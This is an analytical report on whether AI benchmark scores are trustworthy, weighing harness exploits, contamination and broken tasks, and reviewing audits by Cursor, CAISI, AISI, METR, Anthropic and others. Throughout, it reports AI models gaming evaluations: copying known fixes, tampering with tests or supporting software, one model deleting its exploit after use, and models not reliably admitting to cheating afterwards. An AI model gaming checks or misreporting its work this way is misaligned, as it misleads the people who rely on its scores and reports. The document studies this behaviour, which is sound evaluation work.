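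Some readers went further than the Berkeley team. In *Stop trusting LLM benchmarks* (2026), the blogger hrbrmstr wrote that Berkeley had shown that the scores "measure, well, nothing". A hack rate of 100% doesn't show this, because it measures how much an agent could cheat, and an agent that could cheat may still have done the work. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) also notes that models' scores on different benchmarks are highly correlated, even across subjects, which is some evidence that the scores measure something. But the correlation doesn't rule out gaming, since a more capable model might also be better at finding exploits.

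The team's claim that readers have no principled way to tell solving from exploiting is too strong for benchmarks that publish records of their runs. NIST points out that the SWE-bench project hosts logs for the entries on its leaderboard. When users discovered a loophole involving the projects' version history, outsiders could use the logs to measure its effect. They can't do this with a launch table that gives only a pass rate.

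In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same complaint as the Berkeley team. They argue that a pass or fail result alone can mislead because shortcuts and faults in the benchmark may raise or lower the score. But they propose analysing the logs systematically, the kind of after-the-fact check that Wang and colleagues consider unreliable.

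Terminal-Bench's maintainers also chose to check runs afterwards, according to their *Leaderboard integrity update*. They had found several cases of gaming on their leaderboard, and now require a full record of every passing attempt. An AI judge reads the records, and any attempt that involved reward hacking scores zero. The maintainers treat cheating by submitters as a separate and worse offence. They remove the whole entry if a submitter alters the benchmark to gain an advantage or gives the agent information about specific tasks.

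### "A hole is not a theft"

Critics made the opposite case on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. On 11 April 2026, a user posted a link there to the team's account of the audit, *How We Broke Top AI Agent Benchmarks* (2026). One critic, mzelling, was not surprised that an agent could falsify its score when it controls the computer that records the score. To mzelling, it was more interesting whether agents do this without a researcher steering them towards it, and the team had shown only "how benchmarks could in theory be gamed".

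That last remark was slightly unfair. Another commenter pointed out that the team's post had a section on gaming that had already happened. Mzelling replied that researchers had known about such cases for some time and were guarding against them.

Several critics argued that trusting a score requires trusting whoever reports it. According to boring-human, benchmarks are "on the honor system". Keeping a test secret stops models from cheating on it, but the people who wrote the test could still cheat. Lerc added that a company willing to fake a result doesn't need a harness exploit, since it could make up a number. On this view, securing the harness would not stop a dishonest company, and an honest one would discard a score its model got by cheating. Mzelling therefore trusts a figure from OpenAI more than the same figure from a pair of students announcing a record on Twitter.

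The weak point in this argument is that an honest company may not know that its model cheated. A user called jmalicki made a similar point in reply to Lerc, saying that AI is becoming capable enough to hack a test environment when nobody intended it to. An honor system cannot stop a model from taking a shortcut nobody notices, because it only restrains people who would otherwise lie. To defend a published score, a company therefore needs to show both that it meant to be honest and that it looked for cheating.

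Ted Sanders, who works at OpenAI and posts as tedsanders, said the company blocks searches that would turn up answers, closes loopholes and reads models' outputs to catch hacks it had not expected. He added that OpenAI could skip this work and report higher scores while still following the benchmarks' official rules. His impression was that other companies behave similarly. He cited as an example Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which describes using a model to flag possible contamination and giving a zero when a human reviewer agrees.

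Sanders also conceded that mistakes happen in both directions, that OpenAI could always hire more people to look for hacks, and that testing several versions of a model introduces some bias. These concessions make his account more believable, but he has a stake in the matter, and outsiders cannot check most of what he described. He had called OpenAI's checks "pretty diligent", and another user asked what that means in practice when a company is in a hurry to release a model.

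Another argument in the thread was about incentives. AI companies need accurate internal scores to tell which changes improve a model. That is a good reason to expect them to look for reward hacking, but a weaker reason to expect them to tell the public clearly about everything they find. Meta, for example, put its note about its Llama 4 submission in small print.

One commenter raised a more specific objection about FieldWorkArena, where the Berkeley team found that the harness accepted any answer. If the published results had come from that harness, every agent that replied would have scored close to 100%, but the leaderboard didn't show this. The commenter suspected that the team had found a fault in code that nobody used to produce real scores. If so, the 100% hack rate has no bearing on FieldWorkArena's published results. The argument doesn't apply to SWE-bench. An agent has to take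 a deliberate and unusual step to exploit that harness, so honest runs would produce normal-looking scores even though the harness is vulnerable.

Unlike the critics, the maker of Botsbench, a benchmark for AI agents that carry out investigations, praised the Berkeley work and said that guarding against such attacks had been a large part of building the benchmark. Botsbench runs each agent in a sealed-off environment, keeps the scoring code and answers outside it, and starts afresh for every question so that an agent cannot reuse what it has stored.

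### What a score supports if nobody cheated

Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, has defended benchmarks more generally on Epoch AI's podcast, in a conversation that did not cover the Berkeley audit. He argued that a score supports the modest conclusion that the model can do tasks like the ones in the test. He thinks this holds "short of abject cheating", meaning training a model on the test itself. GPQA, for example, is a set of difficult science questions that experts wrote and checked. A model that does well on it can probably answer other self-contained questions at that level, but the score doesn't show whether it can do a scientist's job.

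Burnham applied the same reasoning to GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. Each task comes with the documents needed to do it and usually calls for a single document as output. A high score is therefore evidence that a person can hand similar tasks to AI, but much weaker evidence that AI can replace the person. The benchmark's name can still lead people to expect effects on the whole economy.

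His colleague Tom Adamczewski was less comfortable. He said that in 2020 he would have predicted that an AI scoring 50% on GPQA would have far larger effects on the economy than it did. He suspects that long, messy work may be inherently hard to turn into a test, so benchmarks will continue to lead people to expect more than they get. Even so, he asked listeners to consider how unhappy they would be with no benchmarks at all.

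Burnham's rule is sensible, but it assumes that the model did not cheat, and the Berkeley team questions that assumption. His example of cheating was training on the test. A harness exploit would undermine the rule just as much, because a score obtained that way would be no evidence that the model could do similar tasks. Epoch AI's defence therefore helps readers interpret a score only if they have some other way to tell that it is honest.

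### The case that the tasks are the bigger problem

OpenAI's audits focused on different faults. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), reviewers examined 138 tasks that an OpenAI model had often failed and judged 59.4% of them faulty, mostly because the tests rejected correct work. OpenAI also found signs that every leading model it checked had seen some of the tasks or solutions in training. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks were broken.

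These faults arguably matter more than harness exploits because they can distort ordinary, honest runs. A test that rejects correct work lowers the score of any agent that does the task properly. Contamination can also raise scores without any misbehaviour during the run. OpenAI compares it to showing students an exam's questions and answers beforehand. They may not memorise the answers, but they will do better than students who never saw them.

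Contamination and broken tasks also make each other worse. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the hidden tests require a new setting called "edit_only", which the bug report does not explicitly request. A programmer working from the report alone would be unlikely to add it. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the release notes of Django, the software being fixed. The faulty test therefore measured memory instead of programming ability. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent auditor's post on the forum LessWrong, similarly concludes that some SWE-bench Pro tasks measure a model's ability to "read maintainers' minds (or to have memorized them)".

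Other testers have found problems that involve no exploit. Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 tasks in May, and agents then solved some that none had solved before, so the faults had made agents look less capable than they were. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, looked at the opposite error in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), which compares SWE-bench's marks with software maintainers' decisions about whether to merge the code. METR concluded that a naive reading of scores may overstate how useful agents are, but it did not claim to have found a fundamental limit on their ability.

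The Berkeley paper misstates one of OpenAI's findings. Wang and colleagues cite OpenAI's first audit as evidence that more than half of the sampled tasks had tests that incorrect solutions could pass, but OpenAI had reported tests that correct solutions fail. Passing incorrect solutions would make models look better than they are and directly support the Berkeley argument, whereas failing correct ones makes models look worse. The audit is therefore evidence that the benchmark was unreliable, but not that those tests inflated its scores.

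The audits show that broken tasks and contamination were serious enough for OpenAI to stop recommending both tests. OpenAI did not say that harness exploits matter less, and neither audit measured how often agents used them. Ranking broken tasks and contamination above exploits would require measuring all three on the same benchmark.

### The case that revenue matters more to investors

Buntz wrote that investors use leaderboard scores to justify valuations. The opposing argument is that a valuation estimates a company's future profits, and revenue is more direct evidence of those profits than a test score. Customers who keep paying for a model have usually tried it on their own work, where a faked score would not improve its results. If investors look mainly at sales and growth, correcting every published score would barely change an established AI company's valuation. The argument is weaker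 for a new company with little revenue, because its investors have less other evidence to consider.

Burnham comes close to this position, although he was defending benchmarks rather than discussing valuations. He named growing revenue among the signals strong enough to persuade people to invest heavily in AI. He also thought that the leading companies rely mainly on their own internal tests rather than on results from small outside organisations like his. He still saw progress on benchmarks as, in some ways, an early sign of the effects that AI later had.

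One objection is that scores may affect revenue. On Hacker News, jmye suggested that many nontechnical executives choose AI products by benchmark scores and have never asked what the scores measure. If that is right, an investor who looks only at sales still depends on the scores indirectly, at least until disappointed customers leave. Epoch AI hopes that a one-point rise on its index, which combines many benchmarks, might eventually translate into an amount of revenue.

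Another objection is that revenue describes the present, while a valuation depends on whether a company can stay ahead. Epoch AI asks whether the leading developers can earn enough to keep paying for their data centres, despite competition from cheaper and openly available models. Benchmarks can help answer that by showing how large the lead is, provided the scores are sound. If a trailing company trains its model to do well on popular tests, a practice known as "benchmaxxing", the lead will look smaller than it is. Inflated scores could therefore make a leading company seem less valuable, as well as making a weak one seem more valuable.

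### Which of these positions fit together

The Berkeley team says a pass rate alone cannot rule out cheating, and its critics say the exploits do not prove that anyone cheated. Both statements can be true, and someone who accepts them could still want a safer harness. The two sides disagree about what to believe when a company publishes a score without the records behind it. Mzelling would give a reputable company the benefit of the doubt, while Wang and colleagues would withhold trust until the benchmark is secure.

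People can worry about both the harness and the tasks. Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois criticised both in *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a 2025 talk. OpenAI also wrote after its first audit that good tests should be robust to shortcut solutions. The disagreement is mostly about which repairs should come first.

Another reason to treat the two problems together is that broken tasks increase the reward for cheating, because they leave no honest way to pass. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and 20 of them reject all correct work. An honest agent with perfect skills would score 80%, while one that used a harness exploit whenever it got stuck would score 100%. The broken tasks can also help expose cheating, since a score well above 80% would be suspicious. OpenAI became suspicious of contamination in a similar way, when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had thought almost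 impossible.

Believing the companies are honest is harder to combine with trusting their scores. OpenAI reported that its models had seen some of the answers to SWE-bench Verified, a test it had used in its launches. Someone who trusts OpenAI's account of its testing should therefore doubt some of the scores.

The argument about revenue could hold even if every score were badly inflated, because investors might not have relied on the scores. Engineers who use them to choose a model would still be worse off. But if valuations depend only on revenue and customers buy based on scores, then scores affect valuations through revenue.

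### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement depends on whether models have used exploits in runs that companies or leaderboards later published. If this happens often, the critics' appeal to reputation is much weaker. If it is rare among the leading companies, the Berkeley result is mainly a warning about future models. The disagreement also depends on how much cheating the companies' own checks catch. Sanders and the Terminal-Bench maintainers rely on reviewing runs afterwards, but Wang and colleagues doubt that this works well enough.

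Those who put the tasks first need to know how many percentage points each fault adds or removes, and whether correcting it changes the order of the models. A fault that raises every model's score by the same amount would do little harm to a comparison, but the effect may vary from model to model. Daniel Vaughan's *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) reports a gap of more than 21 points between one model's ordinary score and its score with anti-hacking measures in place, which is too large to treat as a side issue.

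How much benchmark scores affected a company's valuation depends on what information investors had when they agreed a price, how much weight they gave the scores, and whether customers would have bought less if the scores had been lower.

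## Whether models have gamed tests in runs that counted

Models have gamed tests in runs that produced published scores. When companies later corrected their own scores, the corrections ranged from 0.1 percentage points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.2 for a programming model called IQuest-Coder-V1. Outside testers have found far more gaming by the leading companies' models, but in their own runs, which did not produce the scores in the companies' launch tables.

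In the largest cases, the model looked up an answer rather than interfering with the marking program. Looking up answers is easy on SWE-bench and related tests because the fixes are already public.

### IQuest-Coder-V1

IQuestLab released IQuest-Coder-V1 in January 2026 and claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. It also published the records of its runs, and outsiders who checked them found that the model had copied fixes from the later history of the projects it was supposed to repair. Wang and colleagues put the copied share at roughly a quarter of the correct answers. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so a score of 81.4% is 407 passes, of which the model copied about 100.

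IQuestLab then reran the test in the official environment and published a score of 76.2%, according to *IQuest-Coder-V1*, an unsigned technical review. The first run had used an outdated version of the environment in which the model could access later fixes.

In the second run, when the model could no longer copy answers, its corrected score was 381 passes, only 26 fewer than before. It seems to have solved most of the tasks on which it had previously copied, about 76 of 100 or so if nothing else changed between the runs. Subtracting the copied answers from the original score would remove about 20 points, a quarter of 81.4, and leave roughly 61%, because subtraction assumes that the model would have failed all of those tasks.

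The estimate of 76 is rough because something else probably changed too. An agent rarely gets exactly the same results twice. When SWE-Bench Pro Verified re-ran one model with the leaks closed, 186 passes became failures, but 15 failures became passes.

In the first run, the model solved about 61% of the tasks without copying, while the 76.2% figure is an estimate of how many it can solve when copying is impossible. An engineer choosing a model would want the second figure, although it too comes from IQuestLab's own run.

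IQuestLab probably used an old environment by mistake and did not notice what its model was doing, because a lab that wanted to hide copying would hardly have published the records that revealed it.

### Copying on SWE-Bench Pro

Stronger models did the same thing more often on SWE-Bench Pro. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, which makes a programming tool and trains models for it. Cursor had an AI auditor read the records of 731 runs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort, without knowing which runs had passed. The auditor judged that the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working one out in 63% of the successful runs.

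Cursor then removed the projects' later history, restricted internet access and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Subtracting the copied answers would have put it at about 32%, an even larger error than the same method gave for IQuest-Coder-V1. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, the largest drop in the study. An older Claude model, Opus 4.6, lost less than one point, and OpenAI's GPT models generally lost less than the newer Claude models.

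The size of the drop also depended on the effort setting, though it did not rise steadily with effort. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test, Opus 4.8 lost 5.2 points at low effort, 3.8 at high effort and 9.1 at maximum effort. The drop at maximum effort matters because launch tables often quote a model's score at its highest setting.

Cursor has an interest in this result because it promotes a private benchmark, CursorBench, as less exposed to copying. But it also reported that its own model had gained the most from copying on SWE-Bench Pro, which makes the audit more believable. The figures apply to other runs only to a limited extent, because Cursor's copy of the test environment predated a repair by SWE-bench's maintainers, and models cheated more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. The 14.1-point drop reflects Cursor's set-up, so readers can't simply deduct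 it from a score that Anthropic published.

Scale AI, which created SWE-Bench Pro, found similar behaviour when it revised the test. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that an unnamed frontier model copied the reference solution on 351 tasks it had apparently solved. With access to GitHub blocked, the model still passed 237 of those tasks.

Newer Claude models may copy less. When Scale ran Claude Opus 5 on the revised benchmark with the network open, 32 of 642 runs contacted sites that host code, and 25 (about 4%) downloaded the project the model was supposed to fix. Cursor, by contrast, found that Opus 4.8 used a published fix from the web in 57% of runs. The two companies used different instructions and counted different actions, which may explain part of the gap. Closing the network did not end the problem. Dan and colleagues found that some agents that could not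 fetch a fix tampered with supporting software instead.

Datacurve, which makes the rival test DeepSWE, did a third audit. It found that Claude Opus had passed SWE-Bench Pro tasks by reading the answer, VentureBeat reported in May 2026. Datacurve flagged more than 12% of the runs it reviewed for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Cursor, by contrast, found that Opus 4.6 lost less than a point when copying became impossible. The two findings could both be right if Opus 4.6 mostly copied fixes it could have written itself.

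### Why Artificial Analysis dropped the test

Artificial Analysis, an independent firm, removed SWE-Bench Pro from its published Coding Agent Index in mid-June 2026. It did so because some models had copied the correct solution from a project's history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The firm decided that this gaming had made one of its own results too unreliable to keep.

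After the firm replaced the test with DeepSWE, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 points to 76 and passed Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Claude Code with Fable 5 came first with 77. The Decoder does not report how many runs Artificial Analysis had checked or how often it found copying.

Swapping the test did more than remove the effect of cheating from the ranking. Codex rose because it had scored only 31 points on the old test, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. A rival's copying cannot explain that low score, but faulty tasks might, since OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the old test's tasks were broken. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Indexの方法論*, the current index gives DeepSWE and two other tests equal weight. If the June index worked the same way, replacing a score of 31 with one of about 64 would account for the whole 11-point rise.

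The choice of replacement is also somewhat awkward, because Datacurve had audited SWE-Bench Pro and found cheating on it before supplying the test that took its place. The audit may still be right, and both Cursor and Scale AI found copying on the same benchmark.

### What government testers found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched the logs of its past evaluations for cheating. An AI tool flagged suspicious logs, and people confirmed each case of successful cheating. Hamin and Edelman report the results as lower bounds because the tool may have missed cases.

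The rates were low on public benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, models found answers online in 0.3% of logs. On SWE-bench Verified, they read a newer version of the code in 0.1% of logs and passed the tests without a genuine fix in 0.2%. The rate was higher on an internal version of CVE-Bench, which asks an agent to exploit a known software weakness. In 4.8% of those logs, the agent produced the required effect without using the intended weakness.

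These averages hide differences between models. CAISI ran five models once each on 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks. All five passes without a genuine fix came from OpenAI's o4-mini and added one percentage point to its score. OpenAI's o3 accounted for both cases of reading newer code. CAISI found no successful cheating on that benchmark by the other three models, GPT-5, Anthropic's Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1-0528.

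Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. All 14 models that CAISI checked on Cybench tried at least once to guess an answer without solving the puzzle, and none guessed correctly. On SWE-bench Verified, each of the five models edited the tests on at least one task, but this didn't help them because the harness restores the original tests before grading. Both results are from 2025, and the leading companies have since replaced those models.

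The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested newer models and counted every attempt to cheat, whether or not it worked. Agents had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system, within set rules. AISI ran each model 475 times, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of its runs, or 14.1%. The rate was 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

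These rates are far above CAISI's, mainly because they include failed attempts. AISI says in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that its staff manually review the records behind every capability result it publishes and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in those results without being caught. The UK findings are therefore strong evidence that models try to cheat, but they don't show that any published score was too high.

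AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious or against the rules. The models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Either way, a company cannot rely on a model's own account of whether it cheated.

### METR's measurements

METR was among the first to report this behaviour in leading models. According to NIST's *Background*, METR observed in January 2025 that models tried to raise their scores by changing tests or finding reference answers, "often successfully". Wang and colleagues later summarised METR's 2025 work as finding that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated in more than 30% of evaluation runs.

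METR found o3 cheating heavily on RE-Bench, a small suite of AI research tasks, but a rate from one suite does not carry over to others. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, CAISI found that o3 cheated successfully on two of 498 tasks. Both models are also old by now, so the 30% is best treated as a historical figure.

More recently, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden material that described the expected answer. METR gives no overall percentage, but it details how the cheating affected the result.

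METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because METR then had no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

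The first method resembles simple subtraction for IQuest-Coder-V1. It probably makes GPT-5.6 Sol look weaker than it is, because the model might have completed some of those tasks honestly. Unlike IQuestLab, METR had no second run with the shortcuts closed, and it concluded that none of its three figures was a robust measurement. METR judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, relying partly on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the company it was evaluating.

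OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication because METR had received confidential information. METR says the review did not change any of its conclusions.

### Corrections by the companies themselves

Among the leading AI companies, Anthropic has the clearest record of correcting its scores for cheating. After publishing the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it improved its detection software and found cases that the first version had missed.

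Most of the cases were on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, where Opus 4.6 reached some answers in ways the test's makers did not intend. In runs where the model worked alone, Anthropic found three more such cases, marked them wrong and lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In runs where several copies worked together, Anthropic found 11 cases, blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The model still answered eight correctly, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, three cases lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

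The corrections for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model, were slightly larger. Working alone, it had nine more cases, and Anthropic lowered its BrowseComp score from 74.72% to 74.01%. With several copies working together, it had 11 cases and answered five correctly on the second attempt. Anthropic lowered that score from 82.62% to 82.07%.

No correction reached one percentage point. But the counts cover only cases that Anthropic's earlier software missed, so they do not show how often the models cheated in total. For the single-model runs, Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring configuration. Outsiders also have to trust the new detection software, which might miss cases too. Even so, a company that wanted only to protect its numbers would have had little reason to announce a quarter-point change.

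The BrowseComp re-runs are further evidence of what happens when a model can no longer copy. In the table, the figures for IQuest-Coder-V1 and Opus 4.8 are estimates from the change in total score, assuming no other results changed. The other rows are direct counts.

| Model and test | Suspect passes | Still correct with the leak closed |
|---|---|---|
| IQuest-Coder-V1, SWE-bench Verified | About 100 | About 75% |
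| Claude Opus 4.8, SWE-Bench Pro | About 400 | About 74% |
| Unnamed frontier model, SWE-Bench Pro | 351 | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, BrowseComp (several copies) | 11 | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, BrowseComp (several copies) | 11 | 45% |

In four of the five cases, the model could do roughly two thirds to three quarters of the tasks on which it had taken a shortcut without it. The last two rows rest on only 11 questions each, so the lower figure for Sonnet may be due to chance. The pattern suggests that models often copy because it is quicker, not because they are stuck. It also means that a model can cheat often and still have a fairly small error in its score.

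Poolside, a smaller company that trains programming models, found during training that one version of its Laguna M.1 model was copying fixes on SWE-Bench Pro. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, reports that the model's score jumped 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. The staff became suspicious because the model had not improved in the same way on other benchmarks.

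Repairing the environment exposed other ways of finding answers. Telling the model not to copy reduced the cheating but did not stop it. Some cases were hard to judge. In one, an agent read a published solution to a similar problem and adapted the idea, as a good programmer might.

For the scores it eventually published, Poolside used repaired environments and checked every run with an AI judge followed by manual review. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says the company found no significant reward hacking. But Poolside had built the judge to detect strategies it already knew about, so the judge could have missed new ones.

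### Gaming on public leaderboards

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench named three companies when they tightened the rules for their public leaderboard. OpenBlock had submitted an agent that carried stored solutions. The maintainers removed the entry, and OpenBlock apologised publicly. QuantFlow had given its agent the tests for each task, which QuantFlow said was an accident. The maintainers removed that entry too but invited the company to resubmit. A ForgeCode agent had taken solutions from the internet in several attempts, and the maintainers changed the scores for those attempts to zero.

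All three cases affected public scores. The first two were mistakes by the people who submitted the agent, not reward hacking by a model. The maintainers do not say how many runs they examined or how much each score changed, so the cases can't be used to calculate a rate. All three involve companies that build agents, and none of these companies is a leading model developer.

Audits of this kind depend on how well the auditor reads the logs. Wang and colleagues cite work by Stein and others showing that auditors can detect some failures only by comparing many records. They also mention a case from Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview in which a model deleted its exploit after using it. Rerunning a test with the shortcut removed therefore gives stronger evidence than a log that shows no exploit.

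### Headline scores and models in general

The most direct check on leading companies' headline scores is *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit research organisation. It compares scores that OpenAI and Anthropic reported with results from CAIS's own runs, in which CAIS hid the projects' later history and blocked access to GitHub.

| Model | Company's score | CAIS's score with leaks closed |
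|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4% | 52.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | 56.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | 51.4% |

If copying had greatly inflated the companies' scores, CAIS's scores should have been much lower. They were at most 3.7 points lower, and its score for Opus 4.6 was higher than Anthropic's. With 731 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so chance could explain most of the differences. The comparison is more direct for the GPT models, which CAIS ran in OpenAI's own scaffold for these figures. It ran the Claude models in a plain scaffold, which could have raised or lowered their scores. CAIS also warns that stronger models may find ways around its repairs.

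Cursor's finding that Opus 4.6 lost less than a point fits this result. The models that followed are more doubtful. Opus 4.8 lost 14.1 points in Cursor's test, and CAIS's comparison includes neither it nor Fable 5, whose 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro Anthropic promoted in June 2026. A company's published scores for those models could be too high by several points or more if the models had access to the answers, but could be sound if the company blocked that access, as Epoch AI does in its independent runs of SWE-bench Verified.

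By the autumn, copying was no longer necessary for a high score on this kind of test. Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks in Scale AI's repaired version without internet access. It could still have remembered some fixes from training, which blocking internet access can't prevent.

For models in general, the evidence of gaming is much stronger. CAISI, AISI and METR all found it, using different tests and different models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that every frontier model tested exploited flaws in its instructions or scoring in at least one of eight test settings, and that xAI's Grok 4 did so most often. These settings were designed to let models cheat, so the rates are weak evidence of how often models cheat on an ordinary benchmark.

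Researchers disagree about whether models cheat more as they improve. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that models increasingly cheat on tests. NIST cites an experiment by Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic researchers in which more capable models generally cheated more on tasks that had no honest solution. AISI found no clear relation between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks the details of training matter more.

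Part of the disagreement may arise because AISI counted attempts, while Cursor measured how many points a model gained. A stronger model could gain more points without trying more often if more of its attempts succeeded.

The results also conflict on which company's models are worse. Newer Claude models generally gained more from copying than GPT models in Cursor's tests, but GPT models tried to cheat more often in AISI's, and the highest rate METR detected was in an OpenAI model. Readers therefore can't correct for gaming by subtracting a fixed number of points from one company's scores.

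## How much scores and rankings change when flaws are corrected

The number of points a model gains by gaming a test depends on how often it games and on how many tasks it would otherwise fail. Suppose a model truly solves a share c of the tasks and games a share g of the rest. Its published score, s, is then:

s = c + (1 − c)g

Here g covers only tasks the model would otherwise have failed, because copying the answer to a task it could do anyway adds nothing to the score. If the hack rate is near 100%, as the Berkeley team found, g could be anything from 0 to 1.

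If model A truly solves 70% of a benchmark's tasks and games 2% of the rest, it scores 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.02, or 70.6%. If model B truly solves only 66% but games 15% of the rest, it scores 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.15, or 71.1%. The weaker model B then leads by half a point. It would tie model A by gaming about 13.5% of the tasks it could not solve.

A reader who knew g could calculate the true score, c, from the published score, s, as c = (s − g)/(1 − g). A published score of 80% means a true score of 77.8% if g is 0.1, 71.4% if it is 0.3 and 60% if it is 0.5. Moderate gaming therefore inflates a high score by a limited amount, because few unsolved tasks are left to game.

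In Cursor's re-runs of SWE-Bench Pro, its own model, Composer 2.5, lost 20.7 points when copying became impossible, while Claude Opus 4.8 lost 14.1. But if the run without copying measured what each model could do, Opus had gamed a larger share of the tasks it couldn't solve, about 52% compared with Composer's 45%, and lost fewer points because there were fewer such tasks.

Under the formula, gaming changes a ranking only when some models do it more than others. The share of tasks a model visibly fails is (1 − c)(1 − g). If g is the same for every model, all the failure rates shrink by the same factor and the order stays the same, although every score is too high.

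So far the formula assumes that the benchmark accepts all correct work. If it rejects a share r of correct solutions, the score becomes c(1 − r) + (1 − c)g. A model that solves 80% of the tasks, with r at 0.15 and g at 0.05, would score 69%. That score would be 11 points too low even though the model had cheated on some tasks.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's February 2026 audit is the main evidence on wrongly rejected work in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The 59.4% figure does not describe the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that were likely to have faults.

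About 49 of the tasks had tests that required some detail of the original programmer's solution. One of these tasks involves changing Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In about 26 other tasks, the tests checked behaviour that the description did not mention. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug and failed because of the other two. The remaining seven or so tasks had other faults.

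These faults mostly lower the scores of agents that do the work, whereas Wang and colleagues describe the opposite effect. The audit was also poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong work, because such tests produce passes and OpenAI had picked tasks that o3 tended to fail. The other 362 tasks could contain many lax tests without affecting the 59.4% figure.

If nobody could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score had by then risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the leading model would have solved about 97% of the sound tasks. That would mean scores were rising more slowly because few passable tasks were left to solve.

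But some models did pass tasks of this kind. The 31 nearly impossible tasks that first made OpenAI suspect contamination in GPT-5.2 would add 6.2 points to the model's score if it solved them all in a scored run.

### Evidence of contamination

To find out how far the problem extended, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the real fix and the tests. It then had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details it could know only from training. A judge model rated how much the other model revealed, and a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given away the answer in its questions. People then reviewed the strongest cases.

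All three models recalled at least some fixes in detail. Given part of one sentence from a Django task, GPT-5.2 produced the exact code change. Opus 4.5 named the file and function that another fix had altered and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini reproduced parts of a task's description and fix, including the line numbers, from only the task's ID number.

This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks or their solutions, but weaker evidence about how that affected their scores. OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks that showed strong contamination or compare each model's results on those tasks with its results on the rest. It also used a determined questioner that already had the answer, whereas a model in an ordinary run gets only a bug report. OpenAI still concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected "how much the model was exposed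 to the benchmark at training time". That may be true, but the published examples don't establish how many points came from that exposure.

Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that tried to measure the effect on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises. Models did better on the exercises that most resembled their training data than on those that resembled it least, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Memorization may not explain the whole difference, because exercises that appear often on the internet may also be easier, and models can learn from similar problems without memorizing the answers.

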